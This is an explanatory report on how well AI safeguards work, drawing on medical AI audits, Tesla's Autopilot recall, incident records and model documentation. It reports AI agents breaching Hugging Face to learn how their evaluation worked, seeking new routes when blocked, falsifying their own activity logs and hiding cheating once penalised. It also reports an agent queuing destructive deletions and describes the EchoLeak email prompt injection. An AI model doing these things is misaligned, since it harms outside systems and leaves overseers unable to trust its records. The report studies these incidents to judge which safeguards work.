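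Resolving disagreements is also expensive, because Amoei and colleagues would send each one to an independent second clinician. In the example, that means at least 14% of cases. The audit needs many cases, since a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. The researchers call for a new audit after any significant change to the model, which few hospitals could afford if the vendor updates it often. The paper has no data on whether the method would reduce harm to patients.

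Mammography offers some evidence that people and AI fail in partly different ways. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* compared an AI system with radiologists on past scans, including 1,254 cancers. At the same rate of false alarms, the AI and the first radiologist found almost the same share of the cancers (68.3% and 68.6%), but the AI gave its highest risk score to 122 of the 305 interval cancers, which screening had missed. It also gave that score to about 9% of scans without cancer, so many of its warnings would have been false. It gave its lowest score to 23 of the interval cancers, which suggests that people and AI miss some of the same cancers.

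Checks that would otherwise fail independently can start to share errors when the result of one is available to the other. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial of diagnosis. When the model answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided this problem by hiding the AI's results from the two radiologists who read each scan. A scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading.

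### Comparisons between groups that chose their own safeguards

Among flagged Claude Code sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%), and the gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, such as changes to a live database, where any mistake does more damage.

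Auto mode also ignores standing permissions that let an agent run almost any command, whereas manual mode applies them and runs the commands without a prompt. The 6.3% may therefore reflect manual approval with many of the prompts switched off. It would then be a fair description of how people use manual mode, but a poor test of what a careful reviewer could achieve.

Anthropic also reports three near misses from its own work. In one, an agent tried to shut down processes across a large computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. This shows that its classifier can stop serious damage, but three selected examples can't show how often it does.

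OpenAI checked what its current safeguards would have done during the Hugging Face attack. It reported that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also reported that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

The replay is weaker evidence than a test in which the agents can respond. A blocked agent may look for another route, as OpenAI's agents did after the company closed the first ones. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring after the attack, when it already knew what to look for. The replay covers only the alert, and preventing the breach would also have required somebody to stop the run. Responders had decided against that after a real alert on 27 June. A day's warning is valuable alongside OpenAI's new rule that staff should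 pause an activity they cannot quickly clear, but nobody has tested the two together on a live incident.

According to ComplexDiscovery, IBM's 2026 study of data breaches found that controlling who has access to systems was associated with costs about $226,000 below average, and encryption with costs about $213,000 below. Organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security averaged $4 million per breach, compared with $5.93 million for those that used none.

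These figures measure the cost of a breach after it happens, so they cannot show that a control prevents one. The study examined each factor separately and tested no combinations, so the savings cannot be added together. Organisations with mature security programmes may buy more tools and also contain breaches faster for other reasons.

The same data do allow one rough comparison. Security incidents involving an AI model or application affected 21% of the breached organisations, and 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI. Across the whole sample, 40% had such controls. If these questions measured the same things, AI incidents affected about 4% of the organisations with access controls and 32% of those without:

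with controls: 0.21 × 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 4%

without controls: 0.21 × 0.92 ÷ 0.60 = 32%

The comparison group is organisations that had other kinds of breach. The eightfold difference is large, but some of it may be hindsight, because people whose AI has just been breached are likely to describe its controls as inadequate. The difference is still a good reason to study access controls properly, and probably to adopt them in the meantime.

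### Crashes after Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of these 211 crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before the crash. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

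The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention, but in 82% of the incidents with suitable data they braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve these controls through a software update. Four months later NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes involving updated cars. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

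In preliminary tests with the driver-monitoring camera covered, NHTSA was "unable to identify a difference" in when the warnings began before and after Tesla's Autopilot recall update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that NHTSA's letter to Tesla showed the recall had done little to solve the problem.

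NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026) described three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD) system was reportedly engaged. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about the crashes.

The update may have prevented many crashes, so the ones that happened after it do not prove that it failed. To find out whether it worked, researchers would need the number of crashes per mile driven with Autopilot before and after the recall. That is difficult because, according to NHTSA's crash analysis, Tesla automatically receives data mostly about crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Tesla also released other software updates around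 the same time, so even a reliably measured fall in the crash rate could have another cause.

There is also no useful comparison group of cars without the update. By January 2026 Tesla had fixed 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Tesla could have created a comparison group by randomly choosing which cars received the update a few weeks before the rest. Delaying a safety fix on purpose would be hard to justify, but if a company has to release an update in stages anyway, randomizing the order takes little extra effort.

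Changing the car may work better than changing the driver's behaviour. In early 2022 Tesla released an update to stop its cars braking for no reason, a fix that did not depend on drivers paying more attention. Reports of the problem fell from 300 when NHTSA opened its investigation to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026). However, drivers may have stopped reporting the problem as publicity faded. NHTSA closed the case partly because the demonstrated hazard was low, and it did not rule out a defect.

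Other technical fixes have disappointed. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes linked to Tesla's FSD in poor visibility, and the company's update might have prevented only three of them, according to CBT News. In November 2026 the regulator also began investigating whether a software remedy had fixed the way Waymo's driverless cars behave around school buses. CBT News reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo completed the remedy, which gave NHTSA reason to check it. More driving since the fix could partly explain the later violations.

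### Which elements recur

Among the safeguards for AI agents, the best supported are technical limits, such as classifiers and access controls, which block an action without waiting for a person to notice it. But the evidence comes mostly from controlled tests, which usually measure blocked commands or failed attacks. The repairs to Tesla's and Waymo's cars show that technical measures can also fall short in daily use.

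The evidence that internal detection prevents harm is weaker. In the study of 480 incidents, the association between internal monitoring and compliance partly reflects how the researchers coded the cases, and OpenAI's replay shows only that an earlier alert was possible. Detection can reduce harm only if it leads to action, so it makes little sense to assess it separately from the authority to stop the system. The UK AI Security Institute's quick shutdown and OpenAI's decision in June to let a run continue are consistent with the idea that this authority matters, but the warnings differed, so the two cases are not a controlled comparison.

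The case for a new review after every significant change rests mostly on past failures, such as the UK institute's outdated decision about internet access. One small piece of direct evidence comes from auto mode's classifier, which Anthropic strengthened after the research organisation Apollo Research tested it. Anthropic reports that, on a fresh set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An improvement can therefore open new gaps that only a repeated test will find. Whether repeated tests lead to fewer incidents is unknown.

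None of these comparisons measured how model cards, impact assessments, employers' written AI policies, general AI training or requiring a person to approve each decision affects harm, though the tester experiment gives reason to doubt that such approval helps with routine commands. These safeguards may still be useful, and some may be necessary for others to work. For example, staff may need a policy that gives them the authority to stop a system.

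A pilot in Utah could add evidence about reducing human review in stages. Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been allowed to issue new acne prescriptions. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

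The first stage is too short to rule out serious errors. If the physicians found none in 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if they found none in 500, it could be about 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne, where a technical limit restricts the AI to a short list of treatments applied to the skin, but they would be much too high for drugs that can kill. The figures apply only to the version the physicians reviewed, so a substantial update to the AI should arguably restart the count.

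## Why documentation is still argued to be essential

No study has shown that model cards, impact assessments or logs reduce AI incidents, yet researchers who study incidents keep asking for more of them. They give several reasons, some much better supported than others. A log can be worth keeping because it helps people explain a failure afterwards, even if nobody could have read it in time to prevent the failure. That reason doesn't justify writing model cards if nobody reads them.

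### Reconstructing an incident

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) make the most detailed case for keeping records. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a person's mistake back to the organisation's practices. For AI agents, they look for causes in the system (such as its training data), the context (such as a malicious web page) and the agent's handling of the task (such as overlooking an important input).

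To tell these causes apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. Public sources rarely contain all of this. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker hide instructions in an email and extract private data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but outsiders still cannot tell whether Copilot confused the hidden instructions with the user's request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway, two faults that would probably need different repairs.

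| Record | What it could settle about EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | Which email Copilot processed, which prompts passed between its components, and what it sent out |
| The model's written reasoning | How it interpreted the hidden instructions and what priority it gave them |
| System documentation and change logs | Which defences existed at the time, and what Microsoft's repair changed |

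Real investigations support this argument. Because OpenAI shared its agents' records, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their evaluation worked, rather than to steal its answers. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive. But somebody still has to act on the explanation, since, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, collecting information about incidents does not reduce risk by itself.

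The records also have to exist when somebody needs them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to store customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Under agreements with some customers, it normally stored nothing. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its model's January 2026 break-in. It still had the records because the break-in happened in an internal test, but an incident at a customer could go unnoticed for just as long, and its records might no longer exist by then.

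Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as handling users' money. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that more detailed logs are more useful to investigators but more expensive to keep, harder to analyse and more intrusive for users.

### Establishing who knew and who decided

Records can also show what people knew when they made a decision, which is why Sidhu and colleagues want organisational records as well as technical logs. *Why Most AI Incidents Are Evidence Failures, Not Model Failures* argues that many incidents escalate because institutions cannot reconstruct what information an AI system gave people and when. It illustrates this with scenarios from finance, healthcare and public administration, but it does not assess what caused the incidents, so it cannot support its title's claim about most incidents.

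The cases investigated so far show why such records would help. A short note written on the day could have recorded why OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after the alert in June 2026, and attendance logs could have shown whether Baltimore County had trained its administrators.

But people may document less if they expect a court to read what they write. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and finds that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. It cites research suggesting that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep less documentation. In a survey it describes, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

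American aviation avoids this problem by separating the two goals. Its voluntary reporting system sends reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes names from them. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

A similar system for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. A developer could have both a confidential channel for near misses and a legal duty to report serious harm, but it would need to know which reports regulators can use against it.

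### Giving regulators and courts something to enforce

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reports of harmful events would narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, and help both respond. The best evidence that requiring such reports can reduce harm comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The requirement may have deterred companies from unsafe practices.

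The wording of the duty mattered too. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Unlike the audits of model cards, this study measured something close to harm. But a data breach is easier to define than an AI incident, and these companies had to report specific events to an authority that could act against them. So the result is better evidence for mandatory incident reports than for model cards.

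Vague duties are easy to evade. When the US road-safety regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers gave misleading answers and denied that the problems concerned safety. Wei and Heim report that one manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same problems investigators had raised.

### Providing a baseline

People need to know how a system used to work before they can tell that it has changed. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company traced this to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions. A log of only new model versions would not have included that change. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also record changes to the software around the model.

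A baseline can also be a number. Suppose the manual for a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans lists a miss rate of 5%, and a hospital finds that the tool missed 12 of 120 bleeds last month. If the true rate were still 5%, a month at least that bad would occur only about 2% of the time, so the hospital has good reason to investigate. Without the documented figure, staff might assume that missing one bleed in ten was normal.

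The comparison works only if the figure comes from the version the hospital runs and from similar patients. There seems to be no study of whether organisations with better baselines discover AI failures sooner.

### Making teams notice gaps

"Datasheets for Datasets" argues that answering a datasheet's questions would make a dataset's creators think about their assumptions and the harm the data could cause. This benefit would exist even if nobody read the datasheet. The evidence for it is thin. Boyd's experiment tested engineers who read a datasheet, not engineers who wrote one, and the test of the model-card tool DocML did not check whether writing a card led anyone to change the model.

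Hospital audits suggest that investigating a problem can be more useful than the report that follows. Gelderen (2017) reports that hospital boards considered internal audits effective for finding patient safety problems. Interviews and site visits could reveal poor communication or an unsafe culture, but the written reports left out these signs. These are the boards' opinions, not measurements of harm. If the boards are right, a company that copies last year's assessment or has software write a new one may lose most of the benefit.

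### Supporting other safeguards

A reviewer cannot judge whether somebody is using a system outside its intended purpose if nobody wrote that purpose down. A written rule also gives a junior employee grounds to stop work that a manager wants to continue.

This argument relies mostly on logic, and it shows only that some safeguards need documents, not that documents are enough. Reviewers can also catch some errors without documentation, as Baltimore County's safety officials did with the gun alert. An inaccurate document can weaken other safeguards, as Anthropic's test instructions may have done.

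### When paperwork replaces safety work

The strongest objection is that documentation can make people feel safe without making them safer. In *The Audit Society*, Power described the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s. He attributed this growth to political demands and called the audits "rituals of verification". *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes activities meant to manage safety from the prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely hard to demonstrate, so organisations present evidence of their activities instead.

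Paperwork can increase risk. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2022) uses the term "enabling device" for a document that allows work to start. If a contract requires a risk assessment, for example, completing the form lets work begin even if the danger remains. People may then manage the document instead of the problem it describes. The paper is theoretical and does not show how often this happens.

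An AI impact assessment could work the same way. Suppose a hospital cannot switch on a diagnostic tool until somebody completes an assessment. The assessor notes that the tool is unreliable for children, writes "staff will be made aware" in the box for precautions, and the hospital goes ahead. If the hospital would not have launched the tool without the form, completing it made patients less safe.

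*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that the safety professionals it studied focused on administrative and visible tasks, and often could not say what a task was for. Managers' objectives took priority over the professionals' advice. This makes the objection more plausible, although the study did not measure injuries.

Rae and Provan partly defend documentation, arguing that organisations may need it to make sense of safety in an uncertain world and to convince others that they are doing enough, since they could not continue their main business without that trust. This explains why organisations keep documentation even when it prevents no incidents, but it does not give patients a reason to feel safer.

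HSSIB, which investigates safety in England's health service, offers a better reply in *Culture follows structure*. It argues that aviation, nuclear power and rail greatly reduced harm by building safety management into their formal structures and making it a legal requirement. However, these industries also improved their technology and training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the formal systems. Those systems also included much more than documents, such as named senior people responsible for safety and honest checks that precautions worked.

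Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a 2020 session for Australian inspectors, asked what evidence they rely on when they regulate management systems to influence frontline work. AI regulators should ask the same question. A related problem is that staff who write risk registers know the registers may later serve as evidence. Risk&Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management* asks whether this could distract people from managing the risk.

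The objection is most convincing when nothing depends on what a document contains, as with the bias audits under New York's hiring law. It is weaker in cases like Amsterdam's, where the city's decision whether to continue depended on the pilot's results. One way to recognise a ritual is to ask whether anyone would delay or change anything if the author wrote down the worst plausible answer. If not, the document is unlikely to prevent harm.

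### Keeping evidence outside the system

All these arguments assume that the records are accurate. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. An organisation should therefore keep its records outside the system they describe, where the agent cannot change or delete them.

It is often most useful to record an action where it takes effect. If an agent makes a payment, investigators can compare the agent's log with the bank's own record. Hugging Face's records served this purpose after the attack. If two sources disagree, investigators cannot tell from that alone which is wrong, but they know where to look.

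A model's written reasoning also needs checking against its actions. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. In another study they cite, penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide undesirable behaviour.

People can lose or replace records too, as some New York employers did when they overwrote old bias audits. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports link to archived versions of web pages about an agent's tools as they were at the time of the incident. However, private information in a log becomes harder to protect when more organisations hold copies. No comparison has shown that independent records reduce incidents, but investigators have good reason to distrust evidence that the party under investigation can edit.

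### Keeping records current

A developer can set up its release process to block a new version until somebody has updated the model card and change log. Ezell and colleagues propose that the log cover new training data, feedback and training methods, as well as changes to the surrounding software. Blocking the release prevents people from forgetting the update, but a hurried engineer can still write a vague entry such as "minor improvements". It is unknown whether such a rule reduces harm.

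Templates can also become outdated. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) proposes regularly comparing a draft standard with the documents developers upload to Hugging Face. The researchers processed about 1.58 million files to see which topics the standard lacked. This could help keep a standard current, but it could also reproduce poor practice. A template that followed the majority in 2022 might have dropped the section on limitations, since most model cards lacked one. The researchers also judged usefulness by downloads and likes, not by safety.

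Software could rewrite a model card whenever the model changes. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, had a language model write cards for 48 models using their files and associated papers. Twenty-six of the cards (54%) were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. The generated cards matched the originals less closely in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, which are the sections most likely to stop somebody from misusing a model.

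The test was also fairly easy because Toma and colleagues chose popular base models whose existing cards had at least 1,000 words, and excluded models derived from others. Research papers were the most useful source for the software, but many small updates have no paper, so automation may work least well for the frequent changes that make cards outdated. It could still fill in version numbers and training settings, leaving people to write about the risks.

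The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers seek advance approval for certain changes to a medical device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

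Suppose a company sells the bleed-detection tool for adults' scans from two brands of scanner and plans to retrain it for a third. Under its plan, a new version must find more than 88% of bleeds in scans the model has never processed, and the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above 88%. The new version must meet this standard both overall and on scans from the new brand. The plan also sets a separate limit on false alarms.

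The retrained tool finds 460 of 500 bleeds overall, or 92%, with a confidence interval of about 89% to 94%, so it passes overall. On the new brand it finds 46 of 50, also 92%, but the interval is wider, at about 81% to 97%. It therefore fails on that brand, and the company cannot release the update under the plan. At the same accuracy, the tool would need to be tested on about 250 scans from the new brand that show bleeding to pass.

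If the tool passes the larger test, the company can release it and tell hospitals what has changed. The plan covers only a new brand of scanner for adults, so the company would need a new application to start selling the tool for children.

The plan avoids the main weakness of ritual paperwork because a bad result has a consequence that the company agreed to in advance. It works only if the FDA sets a demanding enough standard and the company can predict the change. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a scan reader, and a business that builds an agent on such a model may not control when the developer replaces the model.

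No published study seems to compare patient harm from devices with and without these plans. Researchers could start with the malfunction reports that manufacturers already have to send to the FDA, but they would also need to know how often hospitals used each device and how often its maker changed it.
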